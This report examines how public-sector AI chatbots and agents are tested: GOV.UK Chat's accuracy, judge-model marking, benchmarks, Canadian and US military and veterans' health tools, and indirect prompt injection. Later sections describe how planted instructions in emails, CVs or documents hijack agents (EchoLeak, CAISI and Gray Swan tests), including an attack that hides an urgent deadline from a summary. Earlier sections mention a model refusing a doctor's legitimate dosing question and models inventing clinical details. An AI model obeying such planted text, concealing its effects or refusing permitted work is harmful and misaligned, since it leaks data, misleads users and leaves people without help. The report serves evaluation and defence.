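The last test is whether the chatbot declines to answer when it should. Testers need to include questions that the guidance doesn't cover, because a chatbot that never declines would pass a test made up only of questions that it does. Making the chatbot more cautious prevents some wrong answers but leaves more people without help, much like raising the threshold of a scoring model. GDS tries to reduce this trade-off with partial answers, in which the chatbot gives the information that the guidance covers and says what is missing. After its first pilot, GDS also let the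 chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. That may help with the problem Bean and colleagues found in medical chats, where people left out details that the model needed.

### Two pilots and a release

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. GDS says accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

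If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions that received an answer, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. GDS's standard is fairly strict, since markers fail an answer that covers only part of the question. LITRG thought accuracy was lower on tax, but it tested far fewer questions and chose them itself. GDS could settle the matter by publishing results by topic, because accuracy on tax or immigration could be much lower than the overall 90%.

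The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of app users surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it lists only 45 survey responses for that pilot. The percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, and most of the 641 participants apparently did not reply. Users also can't judge accuracy well, since they may be satisfied with a wrong answer if it sounds confident.

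GDS carried out red teaming with the government's AI Security Institute and its Incubator for AI, and used the findings to design the two safety checks. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the model, meaning to trick it into producing something inappropriate or harmful. GDS says its safeguards stopped them all. This is encouraging, but the count would miss any successful attempt that nobody noticed, and casual users test the safeguards less rigorously than skilled attackers would. GDS also says that no such application is completely foolproof. The result does not show how the system would handle instructions hidden in a document, because jailbreaks come from the user.

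GDS released the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between those dates, and that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot on the website later in 2026. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot "experimental".

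### Marking answers with a second model

Experts can't read every answer each time a developer changes an instruction. GDS's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024) explains that, at the start of the project, content designers wrote ideal answers and specialists marked the chatbot's attempts by hand. GDS had tried using a second language model to mark answers, but did not depend on it. By 2026 the project relied mainly on automated evaluation, though experts still reviewed conversations.

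The second model, often called a judge, receives the question, the chatbot's answer, marking rules and usually a reference answer or the source page. It can mark thousands of answers overnight. But *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that judges can be influenced by the order in which answers appear, and that they favour longer answers and their own output.

Experts validate a judge by marking a sample of the same answers without seeing its marks. High overall agreement can hide many missed errors, as with the two raters checking summaries. Here is an invented example with 400 answers.

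| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say right | 350 | 10 |
| Experts say wrong | 16 | 24 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 374 answers, or 93.5%. Its ratings would give an accuracy of 91.5%, close to the true 90%. However, it marks 16 of the 40 wrong answers (40%) as correct.

Now suppose the operator uses the same judge on a topic where the chatbot is right just 70% of the time. The judge would pass about 97% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and would report an accuracy of 80%. It would flatter the chatbot most where the chatbot was worst. If the judge's error rates stay the same, testers can correct for this:

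true accuracy = (share passed − share of wrong answers passed) ÷ (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

In the example, (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (0.97 − 0.40) gives about 0.70. But the rates may vary by topic. For example, a judge may miss more errors in answers about immigration law than in answers about driving licences. The experts' sample therefore needs to include enough wrong answers from each important topic. Operators should also repeat the check whenever they replace the judge or the chatbot's model.

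### Benchmarks of public-service questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which testers can compare many models. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 22,066 questions and answers about UK government services. A language model wrote them from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the style of questions on public forums, and three people checked a sample of 100. The researchers tested 11 models without giving them the pages.

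The judge splits the reference answer and the model's answer into single facts. If the reference contains five facts and the model makes eight claims, four of them supported by the reference, precision is 4 ÷ 8 (50%) and recall is 4 ÷ 5 (80%). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low, which here is 0.62 out of 1. True claims that are missing from the reference count as unsupported.

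| Model | Median score | Mean score | Questions not answered | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 17 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.2% | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.0% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.8% | 5 |

The typical answer was good, but the lower means show that some were very bad. For example, ChatGPT 5.2 would get roughly these figures if five in six of its answers scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero. The models also hardly ever declined to answer. Newer models may do better on both counts, but this pattern is a problem for a public service because users can't tell which answers are bad.

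The judge may also have been too lenient. A score of 0.92 is possible only if at least 85% of an answer's claims count as supported. Yet Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were about 500 characters long. If a reference contained 10 facts, about 23 of the model's 27 claims would have to follow from them. Either the answers repeated the same facts, or the judge accepted claims that the reference did not contain. The researchers checked 100 outputs from various stages of their process and found that the judge's marks closely matched people's, but a check of that size might not reveal such leniency. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the 11 models tested.

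The Open Data Institute, a London research body that led the work, announced that models became less accurate when researchers pushed them to be more concise, but the published results are more mixed. When the researchers gave each model three example answers to imitate, the mean score fell for six models and rose for five.

Other benchmarks cover narrower fields or other countries. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) introduced more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions on UK public health guidance and a version that requires free-form answers. Dalerci and colleagues tested 39 models on German administrative tasks and found that no model was best at everything and that a model's size was a poor predictor of its quality. They kept some of their test data private because a model may have seen published questions during training.

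An operator can use such results to shortlist models. The results can't show how well a chatbot like GOV.UK Chat works, because much of its accuracy depends on whether its search finds the right page.

### What 95% means for a whole country

The Canada Revenue Agency's new chatbot handled more than 657,000 questions from 23 February to 30 April, during the 2026 tax season, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If 95% of the answers were right, about 32,850 were wrong, or 490 a day. At the 90% accuracy that the agency measured before release, about 65,700 would have been wrong, and even at 99%, more than 6,500 would have been. If errors are independent and accuracy is 95%, someone who asks five questions has a 23% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

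Whether the agency should withdraw the chatbot depends partly on how often people would get wrong answers elsewhere. If telephone agents answered 80% of the same questions correctly, they would give 131,400 wrong answers, four times as many as the chatbot. Operators should therefore put the same questions to the chatbot, to call centre staff and to people using the website unaided.

Every error also counts equally in the total. If 10,000 people asked about one deduction and the chatbot got it wrong every time, that fault would account for almost a third of the 32,850 wrong answers. A random sample of 900 answers would contain about 14 of these wrong answers, enough for an attentive reviewer to spot the pattern and fix it for everyone. A fault that affects 50 people would probably not appear in the sample, however serious it was for them. Testers need to look deliberately for rare, high-stakes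 questions, such as those about deportation or appeal deadlines.

Evaluators also define "accurate" differently. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which runs the main Canadian government website, tested a separate chatbot, AI Answers, in three trials and reported accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7%. But in the second trial, only 80.5% of answers were fully correct and useful. GOV.UK Chat's answers might therefore be better than those AI Answers gave in that trial, even though it scored 90% rather than 95%, because GDS's markers fail partial answers.

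### Outdated rules, borders and false premises

Benefits and taxes change on fixed dates, so an answer that was correct one day can be wrong the next. AI Answers therefore downloads official pages when someone asks a question. When the Canadian government published its budget in November 2025, the team added new instructions within an hour, and it says AI Answers responded accurately to all public questions about the announcement. Downloading a page doesn't help if the page itself is out of date. During the third trial, the employment department discovered that its own website had outdated information about how to submit forms.

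Reference answers also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues expect theirs to become outdated almost immediately and plan regular updates. Until an answer is updated, a judge could mark a chatbot down for giving the new rule. Operators can date every test question, link it to its source page and have an expert review it when that page changes.

Rules also differ from place to place. In the Open Data Institute's tests, Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. The problem is worse in the United States, where each state has its own rules on unemployment insurance. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a claims processor who had so much to learn that colleagues still called him the "new guy" after 17 years. A paired test can check for such errors. The tester changes only the place and confirms that the answer changes whenever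 the rule does, which is the opposite of the aim in the test on care records.

Some questions, such as "How do I claim the Sure Start grant in Glasgow?", rest on a false premise. A helpful answer would correct the mistake and point to the Scottish scheme, but a model prone to agreeing with users may explain how to fill in the English form. Benchmarks can discourage such corrections. The marking scheme that Majithia and colleagues adapted treats a response that corrects the premise without answering the question as a failure to answer, and gives it no score for accuracy. Testers should include questions with false premises and give full marks for correcting them.

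People with limited English may get worse answers and be less able to check them. AI Answers translates a question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. In the first trial, answers in other languages were less accurate. After improvements, experts scored 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French, and found results similar to those in the official languages. That is about four answers per language, and even in the combined sample, a doubling of the error rate could easily go undetected. Errors may come from either translation, so markers need to read both the original question and the final answer.

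A chatbot's answers can also differ between users who all write in English. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes a test covering 50 US government benefits, each with one question where the person qualifies and one where they don't. Testers can keep the facts the same, change how the user writes, and check whether the chatbot's answer about eligibility changes.

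Testing whether a chatbot serves speakers of different dialects equally well takes thousands of questions, which outsiders may be unable to put to a live chatbot. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that they can build a copy and test that, but warns that the results may not match the real service. It advises doing a small manual test first to confirm that the two behave alike.

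### Disclaimers and official advice

New York, Canada and the UK all warned users that their chatbots could make mistakes. GOV.UK Chat warns users before their first question and links every answer to the guidance it is based on. Such a warning is honest, and GDS found that users expected one and appreciated the links. If a public body waited for a perfect chatbot, it would never release one, and people would keep asking commercial chatbots that are not limited to official pages.

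But a warning protects only people who act on it. People have little reason to check a confident answer on a government website, and checking takes up the time the chatbot was supposed to save. Those who asked because they found the official page hard to understand may not be able to check at all. In the first AI Answers trial, 22% of people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. The operator counts this as a success, but it also means people were acting on the answers.

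Users usually bear the consequences when a chatbot makes a mistake. LITRG says taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules, and advises them to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. The law firm Gowling WLG makes a similar point about Canada, where the audit casts doubt on whether relying in good faith on the tax agency's advice necessarily protects a taxpayer. A government could share the risk by waiving penalties for anyone who can show that its chatbot misled them, which would also give it a financial reason to find errors before users do.

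Operators can measure whether disclaimers work. GDS could count how often people open the source link after an answer that experts later mark as wrong, and see whether that differs by topic. It could also test where to put the warning. In LITRG's heating payment example, the pensioner would have known what to check if the answer had begun "Only if your total income is above £35,000", but not from the general notice that AI makes mistakes.

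## AI chat tools in US military and veterans' health care

Prepared questions, like those GDS uses to mark its chatbot, mostly reveal the kinds of mistake their writers thought to look for. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, can also reveal mistakes nobody predicted. In autumn 2024, more than 200 clinicians and analysts red-teamed three language models that the US Department of Defense might use in military medicine. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses.

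The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, gave its staff AI chat tools for use with patients' records. In January 2026 its inspector general warned that VA had no formal way to track the risks. The military was looking for failures before it used the models, but VA staff were already using their tools when the inspector general asked whether anyone there would notice failures.

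### The military exercise

According to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise for the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Defense Health Agency, part of the military's health system, collaborated on it. Participants tested the models for possible use in summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice.

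DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) gives the fullest account of the pilot's design. The organisers told volunteers from the military health system to imitate real work, such as summarising a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, but with fictional cases. They hid the models' names, which stopped participants from going easier on a product they liked. Fictional cases protect patients' privacy, but they may be tidier than real records, which are full of abbreviations and repetition.

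Much less is public about the results. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias that could affect military health care, but would not say much more. The department described the 800 findings as "potential" vulnerabilities and biases, which suggests that reviewers had not confirmed them all. In its announcement, the department did not explain what counted as a finding, who reviewed the findings or whether anyone merged duplicates.

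The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing future products. This requires collecting the prompts that caused problems and having experts write marking rules for each one, so that later teams mark the answers the same way. CDAO was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) quotes a senior health official who expected the findings to shape policy on AI in military medicine.

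### What clinicians find

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller exercise, led by Stanford University researchers, that illustrates such findings. The exercise brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. The researchers collected 376 prompts, tested each on four versions of ChatGPT and published the results. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate. The models are now old, so that percentage is a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

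Some summaries missed facts that a clinician would infer from the notes. One summary listed a patient as never having been pregnant, although her surgical history included a caesarean section. Another listed a patient as receiving no treatment to prevent blood clots, although her note mentioned compression devices for that purpose, but only by an abbreviation. When the researchers asked for more detail in a note, the models often invented it without flagging it. The models also cited real medical articles that did not support their advice.

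Other failures involved privacy, bias and refusals to answer legitimate questions. Models drafted letters that would have revealed a patient's diagnosis to a colleague at work. In one comparison, the plan for a patient who had fallen included pain management if the patient was White but not if the patient was Black. A single pair could differ by chance, so this result is a reason to run a proper paired test. One model refused to answer a doctor's legitimate question about the dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old.

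Clinicians can spot mistakes that developers would miss. One response recommended keeping a patient's blood oxygen above 90%, which sounds sensible to a layperson. But it did not account for chronic lung disease, which can make a lower target safer. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), an account of a similar workshop, gives the same reason for involving clinicians.

The mix of failures also depended on the task. Of the 39 inappropriate responses to summarising tasks, 26 contained inaccuracies and 8 could have harmed a patient. Of the 72 inappropriate treatment plans, 25 contained inaccuracies and 33 could have caused harm. The military tested both kinds of task, so a combined total could hide this difference.

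### Five totals from one exercise

The number of findings depends on what the organisers count. The Stanford results would support any of these totals:

| What counts as one finding | Total |
|---|---|
| Each problem in a response (harm, privacy, inaccuracy or bias) | 359 |
| Each inappropriate response | 303 |
| Each prompt that at least one version failed | 178 |
| Each response that could harm a patient | 71 |
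| Each prompt that all four versions failed | 12 |

The workshop described in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* counted a response only if the prompt was realistic and the response could cause clinical harm. Under a similar rule, the Stanford failure rate would fall from 20.1% to about 5% (71 of 1,504 responses), with no change in the models' answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether 800 findings is a lot without knowing the military's rule for counting them.

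### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts, which the department has not published. With about 200 participants, 800 findings is roughly four each. That would be a failure rate of 40% if each participant made 10 attempts, but only 4% if each made 100.

Even with that figure, the result would not be the error rate that patients would face. Red teamers choose questions they expect a model to get wrong, so the failure rate they find may be far higher than the rate on routine questions. It can also be too low if they don't know where the model is weak.

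The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time, someone who asks 10 times has a 40% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same model will therefore look much more dangerous to a team that counts the worst of 10 answers than to one that counts only the first. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for reasons like this. Two rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same thing under comparable conditions.

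The instructions given to testers can also change the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming efforts, then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm. Human clinicians may respond differently from an AI attacker, but the military's participants also worked from instructions. If these included examples of biased answers, participants may have reported more bias.

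Rewards may have a similar effect. The Department of Defense offered a financial bounty in an earlier exercise in spring 2024. Paying for each finding gives participants a reason to report many small problems rather than spend time on one serious problem. The two exercises' totals would therefore be hard to compare even if the models were the same.

### What to record

To compare three models, organisers should give each the same prompts or assign participants to models at random. Otherwise, pharmacists might test one model and administrators another. Organisers should record every attempt, including those where the model answered well, along with the model version, its settings and the time each participant spent. Two reviewers should then classify any problems in each response by type and severity, without knowing which model produced it.

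Recording duplicate findings before removing them helps to show how much remains undiscovered. A method developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next finding will be new by dividing the number of weaknesses reported exactly once by the total number of findings. If 400 of 800 findings were weaknesses reported only once, the next finding would have about a 50% chance of being new, and it would be too early to stop testing. If only 16 were, the chance would be about 2%. The estimate assumes that the next tester resembles the earlier ones, so it can't show what a midwife would find if no midwife took part.

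A test after a fix needs results for each prompt, because totals can mislead. Suppose a model fails 100 of 400 prompts before the fix and 85 after it. These totals could come from 30 new passes and 15 new failures. If the fix had no overall effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the totals could also come from 60 new passes and 45 new failures, in which case the figure would be about 17%. The operator would then have weak evidence of any improvement, and should look closely at the 45 new failures.

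The Stanford results show that such changes are easy to misread. GPT-3.5, the oldest version, answered 279 prompts appropriately, but 81 of these (29%) got an inappropriate answer from at least one of the three newer versions. (The paper's abstract gives 21.5%, which is the share of all 376 prompts.) This is a reason for more testing before deployment, as Chang and colleagues say. But each version answered each prompt only once, and the newer versions had three chances between them to fail. An unchanged model that failed at random 10% of the time would also fail 27% of those prompts at least once in three further tries. As in a paired test, running each prompt several times would help to separate real changes from chance.

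Testers should also write some new prompts for the retest, because a developer who has seen the old ones may have fixed only those examples and not the underlying weakness.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

VA staff could use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which VA built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information, writes an instruction and can copy the result into the patient's record. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a warning from VA's inspector general, found that VA's health service had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. The teams that introduced the tools had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

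The inspector general published the warning on 15 January, before finishing the review, because of the possible danger to patients. It was only two pages long and described no cases in which the tools had put a patient at risk, as Task & Purpose pointed out. The full report followed in June.

For that report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA OIG inspectors looked at an internal app where staff shared prompts, because VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. Enthusiasts chose to share these prompts, so the proportions may not match everyday use, but the prompts show that some staff used the tools for patients' records.

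The inspectors cited a study by Asgari and colleagues rather than testing how often VA's tools made mistakes. In that study, 1.5% of a model's output was invented, and 44% of those inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The model also omitted 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Omissions were more than twice as common as inventions, but the rates of serious errors were similar, at about 0.6% for omissions and 0.7% for inventions. VA's tools could do better or worse, and their error rates would have to be measured to find out.

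### Two tools for the same job

VA was also trying out Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. VA classed the scribe as "high-impact" under federal rules, which required testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so they were not subject to the same requirements, even though clinicians could use them to write similar notes.

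VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed the user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record. The federal instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy gave the leaders a better argument. Staff can use a general chat tool for thousands of purposes, and VA can't test every one in advance. If VA had to complete a full assessment before staff could use the tool even to reword an email, they might turn to commercial tools with weaker privacy protection.

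VA could test the most common clinical uses without restricting the rest. It could take the most popular prompts for notes and summaries, measure their error rates on past cases and recommend the best ones. The inspector general also proposed organised testing of prompts. The inspector general's own staff used Copilot Chat to go through their evidence. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, then checked the output against the sources. VA's clinicians had tips on writing prompts, but no equivalent set of tested prompts.

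### No reports of AI errors

VA staff report medical errors and near misses to the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This is very weak evidence that the tools are safe. The system had no category for AI, and VA could not identify which notes AI had helped to write. A clinician who acts on a wrong note may not know where the mistake came from, and a safety manager may file the incident under what happened to the patient, such as a medication error. Suppose 500 harmful AI errors enter veterans' records each year, staff report 10% of them, and 2% of those reports mention AI. The system would then receive an average of one report a year that mentioned AI, and none in more than a third of years.

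In 2025, the National Center for Patient Safety asked for AI to be added to the causes that staff could select. The request went to the Defense Health Agency because VA and the military share the reporting system, but no formal decision followed. The agency had collaborated on the red-teaming exercise a few months earlier, so it already had hundreds of examples of what reports involving AI might describe.

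A menu option would help only if staff recognised AI's part in an error. A label on each AI-assisted note, recording the tool, version and prompt, would help more. If someone discovered that a prompt tended to drop allergies from summaries, VA could find every note written with it and warn the clinicians concerned. VA could also use the labels to count AI-assisted notes, which it needs to do to calculate an error rate. That rate would be a minimum, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed. To find those errors, VA would have to check a random sample of labelled notes against what happened in the appointments.

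Incident reports can reveal problems that red teamers are unlikely to create, such as a clinician pasting a draft into the wrong patient's record at the end of a long shift. Red teamers can find a dangerous omission before it affects anyone, whereas in a hospital it might go unnoticed for years. An operator can also turn each confirmed incident into a test prompt and run it on every new version of the tool.

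### What VA has done since

After the January warning, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system in its next update and teach staff to recognise AI-related incidents. In May, VA agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to cover AI risks in its safety programmes. It agreed only "in principle" to define which clinical uses were allowed, but promised guidance on testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse.

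VA's target for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the inspector general issued a warning it considered too urgent to hold for the final report. Meanwhile, the tools keep changing. Neither tool could search the web during the inspectors' review, but VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can. This may give clinicians more current information, but earlier tests of the tool don't cover how it works now.

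VA is also expanding the scribe. Robles (2026) reported in September, in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, that the department planned to widen providers' use of the tool gradually under a department-wide contract, after successful pilots. If clinicians switch to the scribe for their notes, more of this work will come under the stronger safeguards, but they may still use the chat tools for summaries.

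### Who received the results

The inspector general published both documents and sent them to VA's leaders, committees in both houses of Congress, the government's auditors and veterans' organisations. Anyone can read the criticisms alongside VA's response and hold the department to the April 2027 date.

The Department of Defense published the number of findings and a general description of the exercise, but it has not named the three models. The test sets and the playbook do not appear to be public either. The spokesperson said the organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias during the evaluation, but that doesn't explain keeping the names secret afterwards. The case for withholding the prompts is stronger, because developers could train their models on them. The department could still publish its scoring rule, the number of attempts and each model's failure rate by task and severity.

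Defence personnel now have much wider access to AI through GenAI.mil, a CDAO service that offers all of them frontier models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The 2024 results don't measure how these models perform, but the department could run the same test set on each of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to test models throughout their use and to set up a benchmarking repository.

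VA could use the same test set because its clinicians also use chat tools to summarise notes. Neither of the inspector general's documents mentions the military exercise. If the Defense Health Agency shared the prompts and marking rules privately, VA could start measuring errors in its own tools without waiting for the new incident category.

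## Hidden instructions in documents and messages

The clinicians who tested the military's models typed every prompt themselves. Outsiders who want to misuse a public body's assistant usually can't type prompts into it, but they may be able to plant instructions in an email, form or web page that it will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can give them some control over the assistant without logging in. For example, a job applicant could hide text in a CV that tells a screening model to recommend an interview.

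### Why a model can't reliably separate data from commands

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. It was written by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. Many websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a command written in SQL, the language of databases, so a visitor could type extra commands and read or change the whole database. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

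Language models have no equivalent separation, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document all reach the model as one sequence of text. The model then predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the document or train the model to give its contents less weight. Both measures make an attack harder, but the model still processes the markers and the document the same way as the rest of the text. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

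David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as completely as programmers fixed the database problem. He advises operators to reduce its likelihood, limit the damage, and distrust any product that claims to stop it. If a service can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He doubts that anyone can guarantee protection, but models can still become much harder to attack, as they did in 2026.

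### When following an instruction becomes a data leak

The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what the assistant can access and do. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. An outsider's text can cause such a system to find private data and send it to the outsider. If the system has no way to send information out, the same text may still distort a summary, but it can't get private data to the outsider.

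A caseworker's assistant could easily have all three, since it might read claimants' emails, open their case files and send replies. Removing any one of them prevents data theft but not every other harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a planted instruction tells an assistant to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the system, but in a benefits office a claimant could lose the right to appeal as a result.

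The user in that scenario sees an ordinary summary. A reviewer who checks only the assistant's final answer will also miss an attack that hides its effects in this way.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant searches a user's emails and documents to answer questions. Public bodies use Copilot, and the veterans' hospitals in the previous section use a related product, Copilot Chat.

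An attacker could exploit the flaw by sending an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it could have exposed any data in the material Copilot was working with, without any specific action by the user. The researchers called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI product. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the data could have come from any Microsoft 365 service connected to the user's account.

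Copilot's permissions are meant to limit it to data that its user may see, but a stranger's email could influence what Copilot did with that data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the researchers said an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The potential loss depended on the user's own access, so a caseworker who could open thousands of files would have exposed far more than a colleague who could open ten.

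Microsoft finished the fix in May and applied it on its own servers. The flaw became public on 11 June, when the researchers published their report and an entry appeared in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and describes the flaw as "AI command injection" in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The full record in the vulnerability database GCVE names the product but has a dash in place of a version number.

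Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything and that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Because Microsoft fixed it centrally, no council or hospital could forget to install the update. But customers had used a vulnerable assistant for at least four months, and the catalogue entry didn't say which kinds of data were at risk or what operators could look for in their own records. To find that out, they had to read the researchers' report.

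### How CAISI tests agents

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, measures how often planted instructions take over an agent, an attack it calls agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests with AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich. The agent works in a simulated office, travel service, messaging system or bank, so the attacks expose no real files. Testers give the agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read while doing that task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

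CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, so that they could not tailor an attack to the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red teamers had not designed them for.

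The model is too old for either figure to describe current models. The gap between the figures still matters, since a new model may resist well-known attacks only because its developer trained it on them. A supplier that reports a low attack success rate should therefore also say whether anyone designed attacks for that particular model.

CAISI also found that averages can hide the most serious risks. The average success rate across five planted tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

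### How small rates add up

When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of those five tasks instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. An attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts 39% of the time, and at least once in 1,000 attempts more than 99% of the time. But that assumption may not hold in practice. With a 57% chance on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, yet CAISI's average success rate reached only 80%.

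The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measurements from the security firm Gray Swan that allow a fuller comparison.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if every attempt had a 4.7% chance | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula overstates the risk here, probably because some attacks almost always fail while others succeed quite easily. An operator should therefore ask for rates measured over many attempts rather than calculate them from a single one. The measured rate of 63% over many attempts is still far higher than the 4.7% for a single attempt, and an attacker who learns from each failure might succeed even more often.

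If a council uses a product that anyone can buy, an attacker can also refine a hidden instruction on their own subscription, where the council can't see the failed attempts, and send the council only the version that works.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The scenario with the hidden deadline comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers, CAISI and the UK institute. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

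Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though their success rate was only 0.5%. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of scenarios hijacked may be more useful to an operator than the success rate, because a real attacker needs only one route that works.

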